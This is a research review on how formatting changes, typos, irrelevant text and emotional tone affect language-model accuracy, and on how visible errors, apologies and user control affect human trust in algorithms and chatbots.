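According to *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), Sclar and colleagues showed in 2024 that changes to spacing, separators and capital letters could move the accuracy of some models by up to 76 percentage points. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites another 2024 result, a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat. A 2024 comparison found that the more capable GPT-4 was less sensitive to format than GPT-3.5 but still affected by it.

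In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on six multiple-choice exams. They altered the questions in ways that left the correct answer unchanged, such as adding typos, deleting minor words, or putting stray spaces, line breaks and quotation marks around the prompt. The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the six exams, for the most damaging change of each type.

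| Model | Typos and other damage to words | Stray characters around the prompt | Added context, such as personas or emotional phrases | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

Stray characters sharply lowered the small Llama model's scores but hardly affected those of the two commercial models. Damage to words lowered GPT-5's scores about as much as the small Llama's. These numbers overstate what a typical user would notice, because they come from the worst change of each type and because the researchers ran each prompt once, so they could not remove random variation. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, one of the six exams, by about 2 points. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have made it look more fragile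 than in normal use.

Some apparent sensitivity to format comes from scoring programs, which can reject a correct answer because of a layout that a person would accept. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) compared four models on seven tasks, specifying the answer format in five ways. The models differed sharply, and much of the difference in accuracy depended on whether the scoring program could read the answer.

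### Irrelevant text in maths problems

Irrelevant details in a maths problem can mislead AI systems, such as the number of pears a girl's brother has when the question is about her apples. *DAGGER* (2026) added distractors like this to maths problems in Bengali. On one set, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B, a small model, fell from 53.7% to 13.0%. Models trained to reason at length before answering did much better overall but still lost 14 to 20 percentage points. The most harmful distractors were quantities that belonged to someone other than the person in the question.

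Larger models lose less accuracy, even when the added text has nothing to do with the problem. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added a random document to problems from AIME 2025, an American maths competition. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 87.7% to 81.3%, and a random chat history had a slightly smaller effect. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the larger drop is about two problems. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the model's accuracy fell 12 percentage points with either addition.

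Newer models seem to be almost unaffected by one kind of irrelevant text. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) inserted superfluous steps into the working of maths problems. The accuracy of GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash changed by no more than one percentage point and stayed at 99% or above, while the older GPT-4o-mini fell from 100% to 96%. This result does not contradict the losses on AIME and GPQA, because the superfluous steps at least concerned the problem being solved, and the problems were easy for the models.

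### Typos and tone

Typos can still make AI systems less accurate. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard in a tenth of the words of each question. GPT-5.4's average accuracy on four tests of reading, common sense and arithmetic fell from 90.8% to 81.5%. The drop was slightly smaller for GPT-4o, an older model. Filler words such as "um" and "you know" barely reduced accuracy in the smaller models the researchers tested them on.

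The likely reason is that language models process text as tokens, which are whole words or common pieces of words. A typo breaks a familiar word into unusual fragments, while an added "um" leaves the other words intact. Users consider both equally irrelevant, so their judgment gives little guidance on which irrelevant features affect a model. Part of the measured loss may instead come from missing information. Most of the arithmetic failures involved mistyped numbers, which a reader may be unable to recover from the rest of the question.

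Studies disagree on whether reasoning before answering helps models handle damaged text. GPT-5.4 lost 14.7 points to the mistyped letters with its reasoning mode on and 9.3 with it off. Romanou and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning slightly reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from damaged words, from 2.8 to 2.4 points. The studies tested different models and different amounts of damage, so both results may be right.

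The fullest measurements for medical advice come from older models. In the 2025 study by Gourabathina and colleagues, typos raised the flip rate for whether a patient should manage at home by 7.0 points over the random baseline. Extra spaces raised it by 6.4 points, a hesitant tone by 9.8, and colourful, dramatic language by 12.9. These are averages over GPT-4 and three other models. Dramatic language also made the models withdraw a recommendation for care 6.5 points more often, but the corresponding rise for typos was 1.0 and could have been chance. A typo can therefore make advice less urgent, as in the blood clot case, but this is not typical. The study also used a small language model to rewrite the messages for tone and to classify the advice, which may have introduced errors.

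A dramatic message might affect a doctor too, so in their 2026 test of tone and gender cues, Gourabathina and colleagues had ten physicians judge the original and altered cases, without showing any physician two versions of the same case. GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority verdict on 91.7% of the original cases, slightly more often than individual physicians did, but its score fell by 10.1 points when the patient wrote colourfully. In cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same, the average score over all the changes fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o and 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B, but rose by 0.8 for the physicians. MedGemma-27B was the least accurate of the five models on the original cases but lost only 1.3 points, so a model's accuracy on cleanly written cases is a poor guide to how consistent its advice will be when patients write in their own way.

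## How much trust does any visible error cost, and does it come back?

People tend to trust a system less after watching it make mistakes, even when they cannot see what caused them. Researchers need to know how large this loss ordinarily is before they can say whether a typo or a hospital marking adds to it. In the best-known experiments, people who had seen a statistical model's results rated their confidence in it up to about half a point lower on a five-point scale than people who had not. Whether trust returns is less clear. Some changes make people more willing to use a system they know to be imperfect, but most of the experiments did not test whether people who had lost trust regained it.

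### Watching a model make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people played a university admissions officer. They read details of real former MBA students, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how well each had done, as a percentile of their class. A statistical model made predictions from the same details.

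The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group saw the model's predictions for 15 students, each with the student's true percentile. Another made its own 15 predictions and saw how far off they were. A third saw both sets of results, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their bonus in ten more rounds, at $1 for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the truth. This choice measured reliance. Participants later rated their confidence in the model and in themselves from 1 to 5, which is closer to a measure of trust.

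The other studies varied this design. In one, everyone saw both sets of results, and only the rule for the bonus differed. Two online studies replaced the students with US states, which participants ranked by number of departing airline passengers. In the last, people chose between the model and an earlier participant instead of between the model and themselves.

The model forecast more accurately than people in every study. Human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's in the MBA student studies and 90–97% more in the airline passenger studies. Yet in all four studies that made the comparison, people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Of the 741 participants who saw how both the model and the human performed, 610 saw the model do better. Those 610 still chose it less often than people who had not seen its results, though the difference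 in the smaller airline study could have been due to chance.

The table compares average confidence in the control group with confidence among people who had seen only the model's results or only the human's.

| Study | Model, results not seen | Model, results seen | Human, results not seen | Human, results seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA students, model or self | 3.04 | 2.49 | 2.70 | 2.47 |
| Airline passengers, smaller study | 3.40 | 3.34 | 2.85 | 2.90 |
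| Airline passengers, larger study | 3.75 | 3.34 | 2.92 | 2.78 |
| MBA students, model or another person | 3.30 | 2.86 | 3.11 | 2.79 |

The gap of 0.55 points in the first study is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large for a psychology experiment. In the smaller airline study, the corresponding gap was almost zero. Seeing the human's results reliably reduced confidence in the human only in the last study, where the human was a stranger. The gap there was 0.32 points, close to the 0.44 for the model. Some of the leniency towards human forecasters may therefore have come from people judging their own forecasts.

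Lower confidence can also be a sensible correction. In the larger airline study, the control group expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it managed only 6. People who had seen its results still expected about 15. Their expectations of themselves also halved once they had seen their own results, from about 17 states to 8, though they actually got about 2 right. But seeing their own errors did not make them noticeably less willing to bet on themselves. Their mistake was to abandon the model for their own less accurate forecasts.

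Confidence does not fully explain the choices either. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human, especially if they had seen the model's results. Among people in the larger airline study who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, 63% bet on the model if they had not seen its results and 55% if they had.

All these errors were numerical misses with no visible cause. If the model predicted the 60th percentile for a student who had finished at the 85th, nothing on the screen explained the gap, and participants could attribute it to the difficulty of predicting a career from an application form. That makes the studies a reasonable baseline for ordinary errors. However, they do not show how much a single error reduces trust, because participants saw 10 or 15 results in a row, most of them misses. In the first study,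 fewer than one in five of the model's predictions came within 5 percentiles of the student's actual result. No group saw an error-free model, so the studies also cannot fully separate the effect of errors from the effect of seeing any results.

### Distrust before any mistake

In the 2015 studies, people in the control groups, who knew nothing about the model's record, either preferred it to the human or were roughly indifferent. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) points out that other researchers nonetheless often cite these studies as evidence of a general dislike of algorithms.

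Logg and colleagues gave people identical advice and changed only its supposed source. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" (he weighed 164), and guessed again. The average weight of advice was 0.45 for people who thought the figure came from an algorithm and 0.30 for those who thought it came from other people. Participants also relied more on supposedly algorithmic advice when they predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26). The researchers also asked 119 academics, most of them reached through a mailing list on decision-making, to predict the result for attraction. On average, the academics expected people to prefer human advice.

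Logg and colleagues then used the airline task from the 2015 studies, without showing anyone the model's earlier results. They found that 88% of people staked their bonus on the model when the alternative was another participant's estimate, and 66% did when it was their own. Professional experience also mattered. In a final experiment, 70 people who worked in US national security gave little weight to advice, whether it came from an algorithm or from other people. Their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants who had received the algorithm's advice.

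None of these participants learned how good the advice had been, so the results fit with those of 2015. Aversion before any experience concerns where people start, while aversion after errors concerns how far they move:

initial preference = share choosing the AI before seeing its results − 50%

cost of visible errors = share choosing the AI before seeing its results − share choosing it afterwards

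Suppose 70% of patients in one town would rather ask the symptom checker than a nurse, and this falls to 50% after they see some of its mistakes. In another town, 30% prefer the checker both before and after seeing its mistakes. Patients in the second town liked the checker less from the start, but its errors reduced the preference for it only in the first. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) make a related distinction between people who reject an algorithm although it performs better and "softer" cases, in which people prefer a human without clear evidence about which is better.

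People do not always turn away from a system after it makes errors. Logg and colleagues cite 1999 work by Dijkstra in which participants continued to favour an expert system's arguments after seeing it make mistakes.

The largest summary of the evidence mainly covers people's preferences between AI and humans, with much less on how errors affect those preferences. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It measures preference as *d*, the difference between reactions to AI and to humans in standard deviations, with positive values favouring AI. People preferred AI (*d* = 0.27) when they both saw it as more capable than humans at the task and saw no need for the decision to be tailored to the individual. Otherwise they preferred humans (*d* = −0.50).

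Results vary widely around these averages. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* estimates that, with both conditions met and eight outliers removed, about four in five comparable new results should fall between −0.14 and 0.67. Some studies of this kind should therefore still find a preference for humans. The supplement also lists 13 other influences that the researchers tested, including the design of the study, the proportion of women in the sample and the national unemployment rate. The list does not include whether participants had seen the system make a mistake, although the analysis covers both the 2015 studies and those of Logg and colleagues.

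Many patients probably want medical advice tailored to them, so a symptom checker may start with little trust. If people already rate it 2 on a 1-to-5 scale, their ratings can fall by only one point, so a typo and a missed diagnosis could appear to reduce trust equally.

### Why people give up a better forecaster

One explanation is that people have diminishing sensitivity to forecasting error, as Dietvorst and Bharti argue in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (2020). The difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the difference between one that is off by 10 and one that is off by 12.

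Suppose someone's displeasure equals the square root of the error. A model that is always off by 4 causes a displeasure of 2 every time. A human who is exactly right half the time and off by 9 the other half has a larger average error, 4.5, but causes a displeasure of 0 half the time and 3 the other half, which averages 1.5. This person will therefore prefer the human, despite the larger average error.

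In nine studies with 4,820 participants, Dietvorst and Bharti found that people chose between forecasters by how likely each seemed to give a nearly perfect answer. When other things were equal, people preferred the forecaster whose performance varied more. The researchers also varied how predictable the task was. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where Dietvorst works, the algorithm always followed the best possible strategy, but its chance of a perfect forecast fell as the task became less predictable. Any forecaster's chance would have fallen too, yet participants became more likely to rely on their own predictions, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average.

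Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, found the same tendency in 16 further studies, in which people often tried to be exactly right instead of keeping their average error small. One possible reason, he suggests, is that people remember forecasts only roughly, as right, almost right or wrong. If so, an error that moves a forecast out of the "right" category would harm its reputation more than a larger error would harm that of a forecast that was already wrong.

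One result from 2015 does not fit this theory well. In every group that answered the question in the larger airline study, people thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, but seeing its results still put some of them off using it. The wish for perfection therefore cannot be the whole explanation. People may also judge algorithms and themselves by different standards. A second Chicago Booth article describes a study in which participants heard that an algorithm usually missed their performance goal, then kept to their own forecasts even though they expected the algorithm to do better. Dietvorst interprets this as people treating human judgement as the default and asking whether the algorithm is good enough, when they should ask whether it is better than the alternative.

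Either account would be bad news for symptom checkers, because early symptoms are often ambiguous and even the best possible checker will make mistakes. But these experiments used numerical forecasts, whose errors can be small or large. A checker that chooses between rest, a doctor and an ambulance has few ways to be nearly right, so it isn't clear how far the theory applies.

### Letting people change the answer

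A small amount of control makes people much more willing to use an imperfect model. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict high-school students' percentiles on a maths test, using either their own forecasts or a model's. The researchers told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose the model. The share was 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

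How much people could adjust the model's forecasts hardly mattered, as long as they could adjust them a little. In a second study, with 816 people recruited online, 47% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. When they could, 71% chose it with a limit of 10 percentiles per forecast, 71% with a limit of 5, and 68% with a limit of 2. Those limited to 2 percentiles moved forecasts by 1.3 on average. People who could adjust the model also made more accurate forecasts, mainly because more of them used it.

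In both studies, participants read the model's average error but had not watched it miss, so the results show how to get people to accept a system they know is imperfect, not how to win them back after a failure. A third study, the fourth in an earlier draft of Dietvorst and colleagues' *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, came closer to testing recovery. In it, 818 people completed ten forecasts using a method the researchers assigned them. Half had to accept the model's forecasts, a quarter could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could change them freely. They rated the method, learned their average error and earnings, and rated the method again.

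Only the people who had been unable to adjust the model's forecasts became significantly less satisfied and less confident after this feedback, although their results were, if anything, slightly better. Participants then chose a method for ten more forecasts. Among those who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts, 30% chose to use them unadjusted, compared with 12% of those who had been unable to. The most popular choice in every group was still to adjust the forecasts.

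The draft interprets the steadier ratings as greater tolerance of errors. But the people who could make adjustments were rating a method that included their own judgement, so they may have been excusing themselves as much as the model. A stricter test would first let people lose trust in a system they could not control, then give some of them control and measure whether their trust recovered.

Giving users control can also make answers worse. In the second round of the same study, people who chose to make limited adjustments were off by an average of 17.9 percentiles, about the same as those who used the model alone (18.2). Those who chose to change its forecasts freely were off by 20.3, and those who relied on themselves by 24.5. A symptom checker could let patients raise the urgency of its advice but not lower it. This would give them some control with less danger, but these studies did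 not test a one-sided limit.

Other interventions seem to have smaller effects on average. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 89 results from 32 experiments on reducing algorithm aversion and found an overall effect of 0.23, on a scale similar to *d*. Changes to the setting where people use the algorithm had the largest effect, at 0.55. The researchers recommend further tests of two simple measures: telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and presenting the task as more objective.

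### Learning from mistakes

A good nurse who overlooks a blood clot will probably be more careful with the next swollen calf, but people seem to doubt that a model will improve in the same way. In their 2015 studies, Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to compare a model and a human on several abilities, on a scale where 3 meant they were equal and 5 meant the human was much better. Average ratings for learning from mistakes ranged from 3.67 to 3.91 across four studies, favoring the human. Participants thought the model was better at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently.

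The researchers suggested that convincing people that models can learn might reduce aversion. Dietvorst later told Chicago Booth that a machine-learning system might seem more likely than a fixed formula to become nearly perfect, even if the two had identical records. He had not studied whether people react differently to the two.

Some chatbot users do expect improvement. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked people to comment on several chatbot mistakes. About 10% of the comments on a wrong reservation time and 14% of those on an invented research article expressed a belief that AI can learn or improve. That belief might protect trust, but it could also mislead users. A chatbot that corrects itself in one conversation may repeat the mistake in the next, so a patient who assumes the checker has learned to read "swolen" could rely on it too soon.

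### Apologies

The same study by Ashktorab and colleagues tested which apologies people prefer from a chatbot. Its 162 participants read conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user called Alice. In one, Alice says that she likes solving problems and working in teams, and the chatbot suggests nursing or teaching. She asks whether it would have suggested the same to a boy. In another, the chatbot cites an article that doesn't exist, an error usually called a hallucination. In the third, it gets the time of a reservation wrong because of a time-zone difference. Participants saw apologies in pairs and chose the one they preferred. The apologies were a plain "I'm sorry", an explanation of the cause, or an expression of sympathy.

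People generally preferred apologies that explained the error, but they preferred sympathy after the biased career advice and had no clear preference after the invented article. Just over half of those who chose the explanation said they appreciated having one, while 12% of those who rejected it thought it made excuses or shifted the blame. When the chatbot blamed its career advice on stereotypes in its training data, some participants felt it was justifying its sexism. The best wording may also depend on how human the system seems. Ashktorab and colleagues cite research by Kim and Song in which human-like agents regained more trust by blaming themselves, and machine-like agents by blaming outside circumstances.

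Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether they would trust the chatbot to answer correctly next time. They were significantly less willing to trust it after it gave biased advice or invented an article than after it gave the wrong time. But the three mistakes did not differ reliably in how angry people said they would be or whether they said they would stop using the chatbot. The averages for those two questions combined were 3.27 for the biased advice, 3.69 for the invented article and 3.43 for the wrong time.

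The career advice resembles an irrelevant-feature failure, since most people would say that Alice's gender should not affect the advice, and many would call gender a prohibited feature here. The result suggests that the kind of error can affect trust even when people are no angrier about it. But the study used only one example of each kind, and the examples also differed in subject, consequences and how easily a person could have made the same mistake. The invented article lowered trust too, although it involved no irrelevant feature. Participants also disagreed about how serious the career advice error was, with 40% of comments calling it minor and 19% calling it major.

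The study cannot show whether an apology restores trust. It did not include a version without an apology, and in every conversation the chatbot followed the apology with a good answer that satisfied Alice. Any of these apologies might have worked no better than the corrected answer alone.

### Choosing again and again

Participants in the 2015 studies chose once whether to rely on the model for all the remaining rounds and saw no further results until the end, so nobody who rejected the model could return to it. In everyday life, people can try a system again after a bad answer.

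*Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports five studies in which 1,351 participants chose repeatedly between lotteries whose odds they did not know. They had advice from a human and an algorithm, which sometimes disagreed. The human advice came from earlier participants, who tended to favour the lottery that paid more most of the time, even if it paid less on average. Some algorithms favoured the same lotteries, while others favoured those with the higher average payout.

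In an invented example, one lottery always pays $3, while another pays $4 nine times out of ten and loses $10 the other time, for an average payout of $2.60. An adviser who recommends the second lottery will look right nine times out of ten, but in the long run the player will make less money than with the first.

With experience, participants came to prefer whichever adviser, human or algorithm, steered them towards the lottery that was better most of the time. This often reversed their initial preference. The effect depended on how easily they could tell which adviser was right more often. Preferences between humans and algorithms can therefore change in either direction. The lottery experiment did not test whether someone who has lost trust after one striking failure would give the system enough further chances for their preference to change.

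Learning of this kind also doesn't guarantee appropriate reliance. Suppose that one in twenty people with a sore, swollen calf after a flight has a blood clot. A symptom checker that sends all of them to a doctor will seem wrong nineteen times out of twenty, while one that always advises rest will miss every clot but seem right just as often. Patients who judge by the number of correct answers will come to trust the second checker.

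## Do errors that no human would make cost more trust?

Several experiments have found that people think worse of a system when it fails on easy tasks, or gives answers no sensible person would give, than when it makes the same number of more understandable errors. But in the newest experiment, from April 2026, errors on easy tasks had no clear effect on how much people would pay to use an AI tool. These results may conflict less than they seem to, because the effect is often small and researchers have measured it in different ways.

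People could lose more trust after an error on an easy task because they know the right answer themselves and so are more likely to notice the mistake. Or they could notice every error but think worse of a system that fails on something easy. A man whom the symptom checker tells to rest despite crushing chest pain will see at once that the advice is wrong, whereas a man whose Addison's disease it misses may not find out for months. If the man with chest pain trusts the checker less, that may be only because he knows about its mistake. Only an experiment in which everyone knows about the errors can show that people judge easy-task errors more harshly.

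### An aid that missed easy targets

Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) asked people to detect targets with the help of an automated aid. In one experiment, the aid missed targets either on easy trials or on difficult ones. In another, it made mistakes either on difficult trials alone or on both kinds, and the mistakes were either misses or false alarms.

In both experiments, people whose aid had made errors on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult trials than people whose aid had failed only on difficult trials. They also began to report targets on weaker evidence and performed worse overall. The aid's misses and false alarms had similar effects.

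When the aid missed only on easy trials, its advice on difficult trials was better than the advice the other group got, yet people disagreed with it more. Their distrust therefore spread from the easy trials, where they hardly needed the aid, to the difficult ones, where they needed it most.

These results could reflect how often people notice an error or how heavily they weigh it. *Learning From the Slips of Others* (2018), a study of how the brain responds to errors by automated agents, attributes the effect to salience, because mistakes stand out when the task is easy. Someone who can see the target can also see that the aid missed it. On a difficult trial, both may miss the target, and then the person never learns of the error.

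### Equal accuracy, different impressions

In *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2022), Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues showed people sentences in which shoppers described a laptop or a jacket they wanted to buy. Each sentence had a label, "laptop" or "jacket", and participants had to say whether it was correct. They did not know who or what had assigned the labels. The researchers had assigned them by hand so that they could choose which sentences to mislabel.

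The researchers first had 54 other people sort 129 of the sentences to find out how hard each one was. They called a sentence easy if everyone sorted it correctly, as with "it needs to have lots of pockets and a hood too". They called it difficult if about 70–80% of people got it right, and impossible if only about 40–60% did, which is close to guessing. One impossible sentence was "I am going to buy a new cheap one", written by someone who wanted a laptop.

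Three groups of 45 people then judged the same 30 sentences, ten of each kind. Each group saw labels that were 73% accurate, with all eight errors on a single kind of sentence. Afterwards, participants estimated how many labels had been correct and rated overall performance from 1 to 7.

| Sentences with the wrong labels | Labels participants accepted | Accuracy they estimated | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
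| Easy | 64% | 66% | 5.29 |
| Difficult | 79% | 73% | 5.49 |
| Impossible | 86% | 78% | 5.87 |

Participants' estimates of accuracy differed by 12 points depending on whether the errors were on easy or impossible sentences, although the true accuracy was the same. However, participants received no feedback, and they accepted many of the wrong labels as correct. They accepted 67% of the ten labels on impossible sentences when eight of those were wrong, compared with 21% of the ten on easy sentences when eight of those were wrong. Some said they agreed with the label whenever they were unsure.

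According to *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), people who find a task hard may depend more on an automated aid, even when they could do better alone. They may depend on it less if they can see its errors on hard cases.

Participants who saw errors on easy sentences accepted 64% of the labels and estimated an accuracy of 66%. These figures give little support to Papenmeier and colleagues' suggestion that obvious mistakes come to mind more readily and so weigh more heavily in the final estimate. If each easy error had counted for more than one ordinary error, the estimate should have been well below the share of labels accepted. Participants who saw errors on difficult or impossible sentences estimated 6 to 8 percentage points less than they had accepted, perhaps because they remembered having doubts.

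Doubt can lower people's estimates of accuracy even when every label is correct. Two other groups saw only correct labels, and they estimated 95% accuracy when all 30 sentences were easy but 82% when the sentences were mixed. Doubt also helps explain why people who saw errors on easy sentences estimated 66% accuracy when the true figure was 73%. They caught nearly all the wrong labels, but they also rejected a fifth of the labels on impossible sentences, all of which were correct.

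The experiment shows that people detect errors on easy sentences more reliably than errors on difficult ones. It does not show that they penalize each easy error more, and average ratings of performance did not differ reliably between the two kinds of error. The experiment also measured perceived accuracy, which may not match trust.

### Judging ChatGPT by what people find hard

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) told participants whether an answer was right, which avoided the problem of unnoticed errors. They used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international maths test for schoolchildren and measured each problem's difficulty as the percentage of adults who got it wrong.

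The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems, while the average adult solved 67%. But it failed roughly one problem in five at every level of difficulty, including problems that almost all adults solved. So how hard people found a problem did not predict whether this model would solve it.

Participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that are harder for humans, but they expected its success rate to fall less than a person's. In December 2023, 911 people estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved various problems, and 222 others did the same for a randomly chosen person. The estimates for ChatGPT fell from about 90% on the easiest problems to 65% on the hardest, while those for a person fell from about 85% to 30%. The ChatGPT group overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

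The researchers then tested how a single result changes expectations. Participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT, or the person, had solved one of the hardest problems. After seeing a real success or failure on a different problem, either very easy or very hard, they revised their estimate. An accurate estimate could earn them 30 cents.

After a failure by ChatGPT, the estimate fell by 0.076 points less for every additional point of difficulty. The easy and hard problems that it had failed differed in difficulty by about 68 points, which gives a rough size for the effect:

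extra drop after an easy failure ≈ 0.076 × 68 ≈ 5 percentage points

The same calculation gives about 11 points when a human fails. So participants gave more weight to ChatGPT's failures on easy problems than to its failures on hard ones, but the difference was about half as large as for a person. Difficulty had a stronger effect when ChatGPT succeeded. Solving a very hard problem raised expectations of it by about 13 points more than solving a very easy one.

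The effect of easy failures may be larger than five points. Participants always estimated the chance of success on a hard problem, and they may have considered a failure on another hard problem more relevant to that estimate than a failure on an easy one. Dreyfuss and Raux give this as one possible reason why difficulty mattered less after failures than after successes.

Unlike in the laptop and jacket experiment, overlooked errors cannot explain this result, because everyone saw whether the answer was right. It is the clearest laboratory evidence that people give more weight to failures on easy tasks. But the effect is modest, and the experiment again measured beliefs about performance, which are only one part of trust.

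### When an AI seems less like a person

If people expect an AI to find the same things hard as a human does, they may expect this less when the AI seems less human. To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux had participants divide maths problems between an AI and people. Humans solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school ones, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to give the grade-school problems to people and the high-school ones to the AI.

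Fifty-nine participants worked with "Morgan", an AI with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. Another 58 worked with a "black box", which the researchers described without any reference to humans. Everyone assigned 60 problems one at a time, saw whether each choice succeeded, and earned 3 cents per success. Participants then made a final choice for ten problems of each type, with up to $2 at stake.

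In the final choice, 34% of the Morgan group gave all the problems to the AI, compared with 15% of the black-box group. The Morgan group also chose the best policy less often (55%, compared with 73%). Even after seeing 60 results, many in the Morgan group seem to have assumed that an AI that beats people at high-school maths must also beat them at easier problems.

Leaving all 20 problems to the AI was a small mistake. The AI gets 13.2 right on average, whereas the best division of work yields 14.4. Someone who learned the pattern slowly would have lost little, so participants may have had little reason to work it out.

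These figures come from a small second sample. In an earlier sample of 309 participants, the black-box description also reduced the share who gave everything to the AI, but it did not increase the share who chose the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux found signs that many people had misjudged which problems humans find hard, so they labelled the problems by school level for the second sample. The black-box description also made people expect less of the AI from the start, but the difference in over-adoption remained after the researchers allowed for this.

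This experiment studied overreliance, the reverse of lost trust. But if presenting an AI as less human weakens people's assumption that tasks hard for humans are also hard for AI, it might also make errors on easy tasks less damaging to trust. Viana and colleagues' interviews with students suggested the opposite, that people may forgive a system more readily when they see it as a social actor. Both could be true, since people might be more forgiving of a human-like checker for an understandable slip and less forgiving for a mistake that no nurse would make, but neither study tested this.

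### Useless answers from a parenting chatbot

The largest effects appear in a field experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey shows the answer that best matches the user's question from a stock of questions and answers that people have checked. When it picks the wrong one, the user gets good advice on a different question.

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot which brand of car seat to buy. An answer about where to install the seat would be useless, but a person might have misheard or misread the question that way. An answer about the best brand of baby food would be just as useless, and the mistake would be much harder to understand. The researchers wanted to know whether parents would trust the chatbot less after the baby food answer.

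To find such pairs, they labelled about 2,200 real conversations. They found around 40 pairs in which two users had asked the same thing in different words and Dewey had misunderstood both. Parents then rated how useful each answer was and estimated the chance that a reasonable human would misunderstand the question in the same way. In each of the final five pairs, the two answers had similar usefulness ratings, but parents thought a reasonable human was clearly more likely to make one of the mistakes than the other.

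In the experiment, 905 current or expecting parents each read five conversations. The first three contained useful answers and were the same for everyone. The last two contained useless answers; 451 participants read the more reasonable answer from each pair, and 454 read the less reasonable one. After every conversation, participants rated their trust in the chatbot from 1 to 7 and estimated how often it answers correctly.

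Trust fell in both groups after the useless answers, but the drop was 75% larger when the answers were unreasonable. The drop in estimated accuracy was 80% larger.

The type of error also affected what participants did. At the end, they could choose a free link either to the chatbot, Dewey, or to a collection of more than 500 parenting articles. Of those who had seen reasonable errors, 49% chose Dewey, compared with 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second asked Dewey at least one question. That is only about 15 and 6 people, so the effect on later use is much less certain than the effect on the choice of link.

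Usefulness probably doesn't explain the results, because the researchers matched it within each pair and also allowed for it in their analysis. The user's wording is a more plausible alternative explanation. Each pair contained two versions of a question, and a vague version could have made the chatbot's misunderstanding seem more excusable. With only five pairs, a few unusual conversations could also have influenced the result, although the analysis allowed for differences between conversations.

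These errors resemble irrelevant-feature failures in one respect. Dewey gave different answers to two versions of the same question, and most people would say that wording should not matter if the meaning is the same. But each participant saw only one version, so they could not tell that the wording had made a difference and reacted only to the unreasonable answer itself.

### Bidding for an AI tool

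Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) measured reliance with money in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They expected similar results, with errors on easy tasks reducing use more than errors on hard ones, and cited the laptop and jacket study and the work on human projection in support.

The study's 577 participants, all US adults, first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. For each one, they saw a sketch and a written prompt, and could earn 10 cents by correctly predicting whether the tool would succeed. The diagrams ranged from three boxes in a row to seven boxes with a fork or similar complication. The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then read a summary of the results, including the error rate.

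Next came a series of new diagrams, for which participants could buy the chance to use the tool. They would write a prompt themselves and receive 50 cents if the tool produced the right diagram. For each diagram, they entered the highest price they would pay, and the computer drew a price at random. Anyone whose bid was at least as high as that price paid the price drawn, not the bid. This removes the reason to bid low in the hope of a bargain, so the best bid is simply what the attempt is worth:

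value of an attempt = chance of success × $0.50

Someone who thinks the tool has an even chance should therefore bid about 25 cents, if they care only about the average payout.

More errors reduced the average bid, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. People bid 23 cents on average after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference of about 1 cent before rounding, which could easily be due to chance. Seeing several easy errors instead of one did not widen the gap.

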